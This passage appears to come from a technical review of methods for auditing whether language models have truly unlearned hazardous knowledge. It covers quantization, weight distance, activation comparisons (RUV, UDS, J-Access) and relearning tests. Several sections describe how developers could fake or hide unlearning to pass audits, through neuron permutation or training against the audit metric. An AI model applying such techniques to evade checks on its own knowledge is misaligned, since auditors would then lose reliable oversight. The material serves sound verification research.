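There is a competing explanation, which does not require the weights to return to their old values. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, measured an increase from about 13% to 54% on the same news benchmark. They argue that unlearning often finds a solution that works only within a narrow region of weights. If rounding shifts the weights by $\varepsilon$, the loss used for unlearning becomes approximately

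$$\mathcal{L}(W + \varepsilon) \approx \mathcal{L}(W) + g^{\top}\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^{\top} H \varepsilon,$$

where $g$ is the slope of the loss and $H$ its curvature. With a large enough curvature, even a small shift in an unrelated direction could undo the forgetting.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a return to the original matters more. Rounding also raised the same unlearned model's score on the material it was meant to keep from 34.2 to 47.7, close to the rounded original's 48.2. An arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to repair the side effects of unlearning. Both explanations could still be partly right.

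Developers can make unlearning more robust to rounding. Wang and colleagues simulated rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and trained only selected layers. This lowered the 4-bit score on the forgotten articles from 50.1 to 28.3, but the score on the retained material fell from 47.7 to 32.8. *KUDA* (2026) presents an unlearning method whose effect largely survived rounding to 8 and 4 bits on both WMDP and the news-article benchmark.

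An auditor with both sets of weights can check for this problem by rounding them and counting how many values differ. If almost none differ at 4 bits, the 4-bit unlearned model is practically the same as the 4-bit original.

### Moving back along the path of erasure

Ordinary fine-tuning can also move the weights back towards the original, even when the training data does not contain the erased knowledge. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, using two-layer networks small enough for their weights to be interpreted directly. Each network learns a logical formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". Each bracketed clause stands for one piece of knowledge, and its pattern is visible in the first layer's weights.

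They erased a clause and then fine-tuned the network, in some runs only on the other clauses. Let $d_0$ be the difference between the erased and original weights for a given neuron and clause, and $d_f$ the difference between the fine-tuned and erased weights. The parallel fraction is the share of the later movement that lies along the line of the erasure:

$$\frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert d_f \rVert} = \frac{|d_f \cdot d_0|}{\lVert d_f \rVert\, \lVert d_0 \rVert}.$$

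A value of 1 means that all the movement was along that line, and 0 means that none of it was. The task vector method erases unwanted knowledge by training a copy of the model to strengthen it, then applying the opposite of the resulting change to the original. After this method, the average parallel fractions were between 0.91 and 1.00, whatever data the fine-tuning used. After gradient ascent they varied more, from 0.71 to 1.00.

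Random movement would give an average parallel fraction of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, not 0, because the vectors contain only four to eight numbers. The measured values are far higher. The fraction ignores the sign, so it would be just as high if the weights had moved further from the original. The erased clause often returned, which is the evidence that the weights moved back. When fine-tuning used only the other clauses, and the clauses shared no variables, the erased one returned within 60 rounds of training in 83% of the task-vector runs and 46% of the gradient-ascent runs.

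Kodama and colleagues suggest that clauses partly share features, so training on the remaining clauses restores features that the erased one also used. We don't yet know whether this happens in large language models. An auditor could test for it by computing the parallel fraction after a relearning test, which requires the original model's weights. In a model with billions of weights, random changes to the weights would give a fraction very close to 0. But fine-tuning doesn't change weights randomly, so the auditor would need to run the same fine-tuning on a model without the knowledge to learn what value to expect.

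The study also included a network trained from random weights to imitate the original on every clause except the erased one. Its weights were almost perpendicular to the original's. Training it on the other clauses or on the full data did not bring the erased clause back within 60 rounds, but training on the erased clause alone did, as one would expect of a network that can learn new things.

### Whether distance from the original shows removal

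The distance between a model's weights before and after unlearning looks like a promising test, and Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues make the best case for it in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). They made small image classifiers unlearn particular training images, including unusual pictures of aeroplanes. After unlearning, accuracy on those images was around 50%. For many methods, it returned to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on only the retain set, the training images that were not meant to be forgotten. A reference model retrained without the forgotten images stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning. The unlearned models that best resisted this recovery were those whose weights were furthest from the original's. The researchers then designed unlearning methods that push the weights further away, and these proved more resistant.

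For language models, distance predicts much less. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared 30 unlearned models with 1 or 3 billion weights, excluding those that unlearning had ruined. The rank correlation between distance and the amount of knowledge that returned was −0.36, where −1 would mean greater distance always went with less recovery. Without the six models made by their own pruning method, the correlation was −0.10.

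In their tests on the models with 1 billion weights, RMU and another method, NPO, moved the weights by almost the same distance, 0.77 and 0.75 on average. But after the same fine-tuning, a 0-to-1 measure of how much of the forgotten text could be extracted rose by 0.64 for RMU and 0.21 for NPO.

Chen and colleagues showed that a large distance between two sets of weights doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost knowledge. They added random noise to a model with 14 billion weights, which moved the weights a distance of 404, about 15 times as far as RMU had moved them. The model still scored 56.2% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, compared with 58.3% without the noise.

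Damage to a model can also change its weights. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a model trained to forget by gradient ascent with no retain set still scored zero on the forgotten material after its weights were rounded, but only because it also scored zero on everything it was meant to remember. Routine training changes the weights too. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied WeightWatch to ordinary instruction-tuned models, they found directions for mathematics, emoji and prompts for image generators.

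A developer could also increase the distance on purpose. Reordering the neurons inside a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights greatly without changing the model's outputs. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) uses symmetries of this kind to move unlearned image classifiers away from their originals while preserving their predictions. The aim is to protect privacy, but the same technique would make a superficial change look thorough. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that shuffling could defeat WeightWatch as well, though an unexpectedly large weight difference would reveal the shuffling.

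Chen and colleagues propose measuring which weights moved instead of how far they moved. For the weight $W_{ij}$ of the original model, let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the strength of the activations it receives on forget and retain text. Its importance for the forget set is $F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,x_j^f / x_j^r$, and its importance for the retain set, $R_{ij}$, uses the inverse ratio. With $D$ for the squared weight changes, the score is

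$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D).$$

A high score means that unlearning mostly changed weights that matter for the forget set and left alone those that matter for the retain set. The reasoning is that fine-tuning can change a weight only if the training text activates its input, so fine-tuning on other text would not undo the changes to weights that are active mainly on the forget set.

The rank correlation with returning knowledge was −0.78, or −0.74 without the models from their own pruning method. The calculation needs both sets of weights and the original model's activations on 256 short texts, and takes about four minutes for a model with 14 billion weights. It separates edits to a few selected weights from changes spread across the model, which most unlearning methods produce, but it ranks the spread-out changes poorly.

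A small weight difference should still worry an auditor, because rounding or light fine-tuning may be enough to bring back the original's behaviour. It is not proof that they will, since a small change to the right weights can have more effect than a large change elsewhere. Among the models with 3 billion weights, one pruning method moved the weights by 162 on average, and the measure of extractable text rose by 0.10. Another method moved them further, by 192 on average, yet the measure rose by 0.26.

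None of these studies sets a threshold that an unlearned model's weight difference must meet to pass an audit. A fixed distance would be hard to justify because RMU moved one model by 0.77 and a larger one by 26. FRAG has no obvious threshold either. On the 14-billion-weight model, the random noise that had removed almost nothing scored 0.39, twice RMU's 0.19 (both scores are multiplied by 100).

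## Comparing internal activations before and after

The size of a change to a model's weights doesn't reliably show how much it affected what the model knows. Activations show the effect more directly because they depend on the text the model is processing. An auditor can give the original and the unlearned model the same passage about a virus, record the activations at the same layer of each, and measure how much they differ. The auditor usually needs access to both models' internals, but doesn't have to hold either set of weights.

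The activations can contain knowledge that doesn't affect the answer. A language model multiplies its final activations by a matrix to give every possible next word a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) base a proof on this fact in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. Information along a direction that the matrix turns into an equal change in every score has no effect on the answer, but someone who reads the activations can still recover it.

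They also trained small decoders to write out answers from each layer's activations, using WMDP's biology questions in open-ended form. The decoders recovered substantially more from a model unlearned with RMU than from models unlearned with two other methods, although the RMU model had the lowest multiple-choice score, 31.2% against about 42%. Li and colleagues had found almost nothing when they used simpler linear probes on RMU. The decoders were trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest, so they may have learned some of the biology themselves. A model that never knew the biology would have been a useful control.

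### Separating a targeted change from general drift

Let $s(x)$ measure how far the two models' activations differ on an input $x$. The auditor computes the average for the forget set and for the retain set, and takes the difference:

$$G = \text{mean}_{\text{forget}}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{\text{retain}}\, s(x).$$

Suppose the average change on forget inputs is 0.30. If it is 0.28 on retain inputs, $G$ is 0.02, and something has altered the whole model. If it is 0.05 on retain inputs, $G$ is 0.25, and the change is concentrated on the forget inputs, as the developer said it would be.

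Without the retain inputs, an auditor could mistake any further training for unlearning, because all training changes activations. When Zhou and colleagues left the retain inputs out of their own audit of image classifiers, the audit's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for requests to remove a whole class of images, and from 95.7% to 77.4% for requests to remove individual images.

The retain inputs should also resemble the forget inputs. When the forget inputs were individual images, Zhou and colleagues chose the same number of control images from the same classes. An auditor of a language model could compare passages on dangerous viruses with passages on ordinary microbiology. If the auditor used sports reports as the control instead, a large $G$ might only mean that the developer had damaged the model's knowledge of biology in general.

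### Representation Unlearning Verification

The audit that Zhou and colleagues built on this comparison is called Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV). It uses four measures of change, because unlearning methods affect activations in different ways:

- Active units: whether the same units are switched on in both models, and whether the same 10% have the strongest activations.
- Direction: the cosine distance between the two models' activations on the same input.
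- Neighbours: how many of the input's ten nearest neighbours, among a fixed set of reference images, are different in the unlearned model.
- Support: whether the input has moved away from reference images with the same label, relative to how close such images usually are in that model.

The third measure can change while the fourth stays the same, because an input may have entirely new neighbours that are just as close as its old ones.

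After computing $G$ for each measure, the auditor must check whether the gaps could be due to chance. RUV does this with a permutation test, which pools the forget and retain inputs, shuffles their labels 1,000 times, and recalculates all four gaps after each shuffle. The shuffled gaps show how large a gap can get by chance. RUV then expresses each real gap in standard deviations of its shuffled values.

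The verdict depends on the second-largest of the four results. If they are 1.0, 1.3, 1.8 and 2.0, the auditor compares the 1.8 with the second-largest result from every shuffle. The model passes if its value is higher than about 95% of them, so at least two measures must give high results. If the auditor used the largest result, a single odd measure could determine the verdict. Using the smallest would require every unlearning method to affect all four measures. For class requests, the second-largest result was 99.1% accurate, compared with 94.5% for the largest and 91.9% for the smallest.

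Across three image datasets and six unlearning methods, RUV accepted 98.9% of the models that had unlearned a class and 94.9% of those that had unlearned individual images. It rejected more than 99% of the fakes that Zhou and colleagues built to pass output-only checks without changing internally. It also usually rejected models that had unlearned the wrong images or trained further on the images they were supposed to forget.

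These accuracies measure whether RUV can detect that someone ran an unlearning method, which is easier than detecting whether the method removed everything. Zhou and colleagues also retrained models with only part of the requested data removed. With a quarter removed, RUV accepted 6.8% of the models for class requests and 3.7% for individual images. With three quarters removed, it accepted 84.2% and 64.7%, so a developer who had deleted only that much would pass more often than not.

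All the models were image classifiers. RUV did nearly as well on the one with a transformer architecture, which language models also use. But the support measure needs labelled classes, which text about virology does not have. The auditor must also pick the right layers. For whole classes, the last layer before the classifier worked best, but using that layer alone for individual images cut accuracy from 95.7% to 74.2%.

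RMU would probably pass this kind of audit, because it trains a model toward almost exactly the pattern that RUV tests for. But Zhong and Raghunathan restored most of an RMU model's biology score by cancelling part of its activations. A claim of removal requires a targeted change, but suppression can also produce such a change.

### Four regimes of forgetting

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared activations before unlearning, after unlearning, and after a relearning test. They wanted to know whether the activations could indicate in advance which models would recover. They classified the results by whether relearning brought the forgotten material back and whether unlearning had also caused catastrophic forgetting, their term for destroying what the model should keep.

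| | Relearning restores the forgotten material | Relearning does not restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Retained abilities survive | Reversible, non-catastrophic: the knowledge was suppressed | Irreversible, non-catastrophic: the goal of unlearning |
| Retained abilities collapse | Reversible, catastrophic: the model is disrupted but repairable | Irreversible, catastrophic: the model is ruined |

Their first two measures use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most. PCA similarity is the cosine between the original model's top direction and the changed model's top direction. PCA shift is the movement of the average activation, measured in the plane of the original model's top two directions. The mean PCA distance is the average length of this movement over all layers.

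Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs each model treats as similar. For each model, the auditor makes a table $K$ of the similarities between every pair of inputs, centred so that its rows and columns average zero. CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{Tr}(K_{\text{orig}} K_{\text{un}})}{\sqrt{\text{Tr}(K_{\text{orig}}^2)\,\text{Tr}(K_{\text{un}}^2)}}.$$

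The score is 1 if the pattern of similarities is the same and close to 0 if the patterns have little in common. Rotating all of a model's activations together does not change the score. The fourth measure, Fisher information, estimates how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the model's predictions. It requires gradients, so access to internals is not enough.

Xu and colleagues ran most of their tests on Yi-6B, an open language model with six billion weights. In one run, they used gradient ascent to make the model unlearn research abstracts and computer code over 100 successive requests, then briefly fine-tuned it on everything it had unlearned.

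| | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the forget set | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy on the retain set | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Mean PCA distance from the original, forget set | 0 | 11.5 | 1.4 |

Unlearning moved the model's activations only moderately, and relearning restored both accuracies, so this was reversible, catastrophic forgetting, even though the model had seemed to lose nearly everything. With a learning rate six times as high, accuracy on the forget set fell to almost zero and recovered to only 2.1% after relearning. The PCA distance was 133 after unlearning and still 105 after relearning. Both unlearned models would have looked broken in a test of their answers alone, but the PCA distance distinguished them before any relearning.

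The distance predicted whether the model was damaged beyond repair, which is different from whether it had lost only the targeted knowledge. The model that did not recover had also lost the material it was supposed to keep. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics with another open model, Qwen-2.5-7B. At the lower learning rate, 100 requests reduced its score on a test of school mathematics from 80.1% to zero, and relearning did not raise it. Six requests at a still lower rate also reduced the score to zero, but relearning restored it to 83.2%.

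Unlearning can be reversed even when it changes activations mainly on the forget set. In one RMU run on Yi-6B, activations shifted far more on the forget set (a PCA distance of 10.7) than on the retain set (3.8). Relearning still raised accuracy on the forget set from 22.1% to 78.5%, almost the original level.

No single distance separates reversible from irreversible forgetting across models. A version of Qwen3-14B recovered to 77.0% from a distance of 40, while a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had moved 1.3 recovered from 20.6% to just 43.6%. To find out what a given distance means for a particular model, an auditor would have to run unlearning and relearning on several copies of it, which requires access to the weights.

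Xu and colleagues found only a tentative example of the goal, irreversible forgetting without wider damage. A method that changes selected weights lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 37.8%, and relearning raised it only to 46.9%. However, accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5% to 55.9%, so the method did some wider damage. The relearning also used only retained text. In their main experiments, relearning on as little as a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, so this model might well have recovered too if it had been retrained on some of that data.

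### Placing activations back into the original model

Measures like CKA describe how activations are arranged, and that arrangement can change without the model losing any knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested CKA and Fisher information on 60 small models, half of which had learned the facts in question. When they compared each model with a retrained reference, CKA had an AUC of only 0.65 and Fisher information only 0.71.

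Their alternative, the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), applies activation patching to test whether the original model can still use the unlearned model's activations. The auditor first runs the original on a question followed by its correct answer and records the answer's log-probability. The auditor then repeats the run but replaces one layer's activations with another model's at the positions where the original predicts the answer. If the replacements still contain the fact, the original's remaining layers can use it, and the log-probability hardly drops.

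UDS makes this replacement twice for each layer $l$. The first time, the activations come from the retrained reference, which never learned the fact, and the log-probability drops by $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$. The second time, they come from the unlearned model, and it drops by $\Delta^{\text{un}}_l$. The score compares the drops, using only layers where $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$ is above 0.05:

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \min\!\big(\max(\Delta^{\text{un}}_l, 0),\, \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l\big)}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l}.$$

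A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the unlearned model's activations are as useless to the original model as the reference's.

In one example, unlearning had stopped a model from answering that an invented author wrote historical fiction. At one of the later layers, the reference's activations lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.30, but the unlearned model's lowered it by only 0.30. The UDS over all layers was 0.21. A common alternative, the logit lens, applies a model's final output step directly to its intermediate activations. It gave a score of 0.80, which would suggest that the fact was mostly gone. Unlearning had probably shifted the activations into a form that the output step could not decode but the original's later layers could.

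Lee and colleagues checked the scale with models trained without part of the forget set. A one-billion-weight model that had never seen 10% of the set scored 0.15, and one that had never seen 50% scored 0.50. On the 60 models, UDS had an AUC of 0.97, the best of the 20 metrics compared. A threshold of 0.77 separated the two groups best. UDS also remained fairly stable when the team rounded the weights of unlearned models to 4 bits or briefly fine-tuned the models.

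The score can differ widely between facts in the same model. One model trained to answer "I don't know" had an average UDS of 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for every other kind, such as those about names and book titles. An overall average would hide this difference if most of the test questions were of one kind.

For hazardous knowledge from pretraining, the auditor usually has no retrained reference. Lee and colleagues tried leaving the reference out and averaging $\Delta^{\text{un}}_l$ over all layers and facts. The resulting score ranked 150 unlearned models almost exactly as UDS did (rank correlation 0.994). But it no longer has a fixed upper limit, so a developer can use it to choose between two unlearned models, but an auditor can't tell from it whether either is good enough.

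UDS also requires more access to the original model than the other comparisons do. The auditor only reads the unlearned model's activations, but has to insert activations into the original and see how its predictions change. A file of the original's activations would therefore not be enough.

Damage can look like removal here as well, because activations that have become useless for every purpose also give a score of 1. The auditor therefore needs a separate test of retained abilities. Lee and colleagues tested UDS only on short answers about fictional authors, and it is unknown whether it works for a laboratory procedure with many steps.

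### J-Access and the prediction of recovery

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, look for forgotten knowledge that a model could easily put into words but does not. Their score, J-Access, uses the Jacobian lens, a way of translating intermediate activations into words. Unlike the logit lens, which assumes that activations have the same form at every layer, the Jacobian lens first estimates how the later layers would transform them. The estimate is the derivative of a late layer's activations with respect to an earlier layer's, averaged over ordinary text. An auditor cannot calculate these derivatives from recorded activations alone, and needs either the weights or a developer who runs the calculation.

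The test questions point to a forgotten author without giving the name. Song and colleagues keep only those where the unlearned model doesn't produce any part of the name. They then check whether part of it appears among the lens's top ten words at any of the layers and positions they examine. The access rate $A$ is the share of questions for which it does. Applying the same questions to the original model and the retrained reference gives the two ends of the scale:

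$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{un}} - A_{\text{ref}}}{A_{\text{orig}} - A_{\text{ref}}}.$$

If the lens finds the name for 80% of the questions in the original model, 20% in the reference and 62% in the unlearned model, J-Access is $(62-20)/(80-20) = 0.70$. Unlearning has then covered only 30% of the distance from the original to the reference. On this scale, 0 is the retrained reference and 1 is the original, which is the reverse of UDS.

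The formula has the same structure as $R$, the share of test knowledge that remains, but it uses a measured reference instead of an assumed level of guessing. The measurement matters because a model that never learned about the authors can still have a few of their names among its top words.

Song and colleagues applied J-Access to 398 published models produced by eight methods of unlearning invented authors. The access rate exceeded the reference's in 85% of them, and the difference was significant in 73% after correcting for multiple tests. The median score was 0.69, but it varied greatly by method. It was 0.00 for NPO, which trains a model to avoid the forgotten answers, 0.88 for RMU, and 1.00 for a method that trains a model to say "I don't know". Models with higher J-Access also tended to have lower UDS, with a rank correlation of −0.72, so the results of two quite different techniques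 broadly agree.

They then fine-tuned a sample of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. They fine-tuned the retrained reference in the same way so they could subtract what a model could learn afresh. Models with higher J-Access tended to recover more knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.35. The link with faster recovery was stronger, with a correlation of −0.70 between J-Access and the number of training steps needed. A version of the score that included words from the answers as well as names predicted the amount of recovered knowledge better, with a correlation of 0.71 within each unlearning method.

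Among models whose answers had met a standard for forgetting, the correlation between J-Access and the return of unlearned knowledge was only 0.18. These are the models a developer would submit, so J-Access may be least informative about the models auditors most need to assess.

J-Access also could not identify which facts would return. In the analysis that Song and colleagues had fixed in advance, its AUC for individual facts was 0.504, where 0.5 is chance. The probability the model assigned to the answer was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.582. They suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts, and that fine-tuning on a few of them reopens it for others. An auditor could therefore use J-Access to warn that a model is likely to recover quickly, but not to certify that it has lost a particular dangerous fact.

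### Training a model to pass the audit

If low J-Access is associated with less recovery, a developer might try to train a model to have lower J-Access. Song and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty for J-Access to the unlearning objective, using three random seeds for each penalty strength.

| Strength of the penalty | J-Access | UDS | Revival rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
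| 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |

The audit score improved, but more of the knowledge came back. UDS hardly changed, which suggests that training had made the knowledge invisible to the lens without deleting it. By contrast, some models that had unlearned without this penalty, by gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, had a J-Access of 0.09, a UDS of 0.97 and a revival rate of only 2.5%. A low J-Access can therefore mean different things depending on how the developer obtained it.

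A measure based on outputs has the same weakness. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) propose training an unlearned model directly on the difference between its probabilities and the original's, then using that difference as evidence of deletion. They write that such evidence can be "constructed by design". This may help a company document that it acted on a request, but an auditor who wants to know whether knowledge remains would learn little from a number the developer trained the model to produce.

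Training against an internal measure sometimes works. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained models to defeat decoders like the ones they had used to recover forgotten answers, but kept refitting the decoders as the model changed, so moving the knowledge to where a fixed decoder would miss it was not enough. On a benchmark of news articles, after relearning, the score for reproducing the articles word for word was 26.8 with their method and 41.5 with NPO, and the score for answering questions about them was 45.3 with their method and 50.1 with NPO. On the invented authors, the two methods tied at 20.4.

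The gain on news articles is partial. The original model scored 63.7 on the questions, and the new method lowered that only to 40.1 before relearning, so most of the ability to answer them remained. Refitting probably explains why this attempt went better than the one with J-Access, although the experiments also used different models, data and unlearning objectives.

An auditor can make it harder for a developer to train for the test by withholding part of the test. In RUV, the developer doesn't know the control images or the passing threshold before submitting the model. Zhou and colleagues argue that faking the internal changes would then take at least as much effort as real unlearning, because the developer would need a properly unlearned model to copy. That argument is weaker for methods like RMU, whose training already produces targeted changes in activations. The auditor should therefore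 ask which measures the developer used during training and judge the model by a different kind of measure.

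## Comparing how fast the knowledge comes back

Test scores, weights and activations describe an unlearned model as the developer hands it over. Anyone who downloads the model can train it further, so an auditor also needs a relearning test. This test measures how much of the removed knowledge returns after brief fine-tuning, and how fast. Internal measures such as J-Access are meant to predict the result, but running the test is more reliable.

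Suppose a model scores 27% on a four-option biology test after unlearning and 58% after an hour of fine-tuning. The rise is consistent with two explanations. The knowledge may have been in the weights all along, and the fine-tuning only removed whatever kept it out of the answers. Or the model may have learned the material again from the fine-tuning text.

Cheap recovery doesn't prove that a developer merely suppressed the knowledge, because fine-tuning can also cheaply teach a model things it never learned. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the full study that AISI summarised, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models that predict missing parts of protein sequences. For some of them, they left all viral proteins and their close relatives out of the training data, so these models had no suppressed viral knowledge to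 recover. Fine-tuning on viral proteins still brought them up to the level of unfiltered models of the same size. For the largest, with 3 billion weights, this took 12 to 20 hours on one AI chip and cost 47 to 79 dollars.

An auditor can interpret how fast the knowledge comes back only if someone has measured how long a model takes to learn it from nothing. According to Maiwald and colleagues, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo unlearning and similar methods, whereas the filtered language models of O'Brien and colleagues needed up to 10,000 steps. This large difference doesn't give a general threshold, because the time depends on the model. Among the protein models, the 3-billion-weight model needed at least three times as much computation to catch up as the 650-million-weight one.

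### Fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) separated recall from new learning without measuring how fast the knowledge returned. They made a model unlearn two sets of facts, $T$ and $V$, then fine-tuned it on $T$ and tested it on $V$. If the facts in $T$ give no clue to those in $V$, the fine-tuning can't have taught the model the answers in $V$, so any that return were still in the weights.

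Their definition of removal is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the true year had been 1949, the unlearned weights would then have been no different, apart from the randomness of training. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on $V$ as a substitute.

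Finding independent facts is difficult. WMDP contains near-duplicates and questions that test a skill instead of a fact. After removing everything that might overlap, Deeb and Roger kept 785 of its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They also used the dates of historical events, exam questions from unrelated subjects, and invented birthdays, which they first had to teach the model. The method doesn't work for a skill such as programming, because practising one part of it helps with the others.

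They ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, an open language model. Each run fine-tuned on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. For unlearning they wrote the facts as plain sentences, but for fine-tuning and testing they used multiple-choice questions. They tried RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. Their main results cover models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained knowledge. They measured success by the recovery rate:

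$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on } V \text{ after fine-tuning on } T}{\text{accuracy of the original model on } V \text{ after fine-tuning on } T}.$$

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods, so most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights. The rate is a share of the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning, so Deeb and Roger had to train the original as well as test it. It is often misdescribed as a share of the accuracy before unlearning.

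For the invented birthdays, the rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge more superficially than pretraining does, which would make it easier to remove. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach invented facts by fine-tuning, make unlearning look more robust than it would be for hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining. The birthday result was also fragile. In an early version of the dataset, a few names accidentally appeared twice with different birthdays, and fine-tuning brought the information back.

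A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, fine-tuning on $T$ might recover only the facts in $T$. To check whether the test can detect such selective hiding, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then trained only the second half to suppress some of the birthdays and keep others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, although the knowledge was certainly still in the model. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 83%, so the test can detect at least some selective hiding.

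### The ceiling and the floor

The original model's score is the ceiling, which the unlearned model would reach if all the knowledge came back. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate does not correct for guessing. On a four-option test, a model that guesses scores 25%, so if the original scores 65%, a model with no knowledge left still has a recovery rate of 38%. For the birthdays, if the original scored close to 100%, a rate below 35% would mean that almost nothing had returned.

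Even 25% may be too low a floor, because fine-tuning can teach a model to score better without knowing more. For example, a few hundred questions could teach it to pick the longest answer, which is often correct on WMDP-Bio. The right floor is what a model that never knew the material scores after the same fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger measured this floor for the birthdays, and a model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2%.

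With both ends in place, the share of the knowledge that returns is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{relearned}} - s_{\text{floor}}}{s_{\text{orig}} - s_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Suppose the original scores 65%, the unlearned model scores 27% before fine-tuning and 58% after it, and the floor is 33%. Recovery is then $(58-33)/(65-33) = 25/32$, or 78%. If the original had scored 91%, it would be 25/58, or 43%. Simpler measures give higher figures:

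| Measure | Original scores 65% | Original scores 91% |
|---|---|---|
| Final score divided by the original's | 89% | 64% |
| Share of the lost points regained | 82% | 48% |
| Recovery above the floor | 78% | 43% |

In both cases an attacker gets a model that scores 58%, so recovery, like the ratio $R$, does not measure how dangerous the model is. Recovery is also imprecise. Deeb and Roger's two runs produced 314 answers, so a score of 58% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. If the original model scores 65%, recovery could be anywhere from 61% to 95%, before allowing for errors in the ceiling and the floor.

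The formula is fairest when the original has had the same fine-tuning, since that training may improve any model. For example, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, then tested how well it ranked the effects of mutations in viral ones. Its rank correlation with the measurements rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to its unfiltered counterpart's score before any fine-tuning. But the same fine-tuning also improved the counterpart, so the gap between the two models shrank only from about 0.116 to 0.091, or by about a fifth.

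In this study, the unfiltered twin stands in for the original model, and the filtered one for a model never trained on the material. Maiwald and colleagues count performance as recovered once the filtered model matches its twin. They trained only one model of each kind, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs. In an earlier study, researchers fine-tuned Evo 2, a genome model, on viruses that its developers had left out of the training data, and some of its abilities improved. Evo 2 has no unfiltered twin, so nobody can tell how much of the filter's effect the fine-tuning reversed.

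### Speed compared with a retrained reference

A retrained reference model also provides a baseline for relearning speed. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made small image generators forget either the digit 1 or male faces. They then trained each model for 50 steps on 20 images of what it had forgotten and measured the change in how often it produced such images. They divided this change by the corresponding change in a reference model originally trained without such images. A result of 1 means that the unlearned model relearned as fast as the reference learned.

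For the digit, the results ranged from 0 to 0.32, and for the faces from 1.33 to 1.53. Four unlearning methods were used in both experiments, and with all four, the models relearned the digit more slowly than the reference but the faces faster. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the models had truly forgotten the digit but still encoded the faces. A relearning test on one kind of material is therefore little evidence of whether a model has forgotten another.

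The conclusion about the faces is better supported than the one about the digit. A model with no trace of the digit should learn it about as fast as the reference, so a result far below 1 needs a separate explanation. Gradient ascent, which scored 0, had ruined the model's images. But damage can't fully explain the low scores, because other methods scored between 0.26 and 0.29 with image quality nearly intact. Each figure comes from a single run with 128 generated images, which is enough to show the reversal but not to rank the methods.

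Mandal and Gottwald's comparison required a reference model but not the pre-unlearning checkpoint. They skipped the test for their largest generator because training a reference model for it would have cost too much.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, reduce the whole relearning curve to one number. At each of $K$ steps, they take the model's error on the forget set, $\Phi(\theta_t)$, subtract the lowest error that training can reach, $\Phi^*$, and add up the results:

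$$\text{delay} = \sum_{t=0}^{K} \big[\Phi(\theta_t) - \Phi^*\big].$$

A model that relearns slowly has a longer delay, but so does one that starts with a larger error. Suppose two models halve their excess error at every step, one starting from 4 and the other from 2. Their delays approach $4+2+1+\dots = 8$ and $2+1+\dots = 4$, although they relearn at the same rate. Tran and Woo derive an upper limit for gradient descent that likewise multiplies the starting error by a measure of training difficulty. A developer could therefore lengthen the delay by making the model worse. In Tran and Woo's tests on image classifiers, a method called SALUN had a long delay, but in one setting the model it produced was only 57% accurate on retained images, compared with 93% for a retrained reference.

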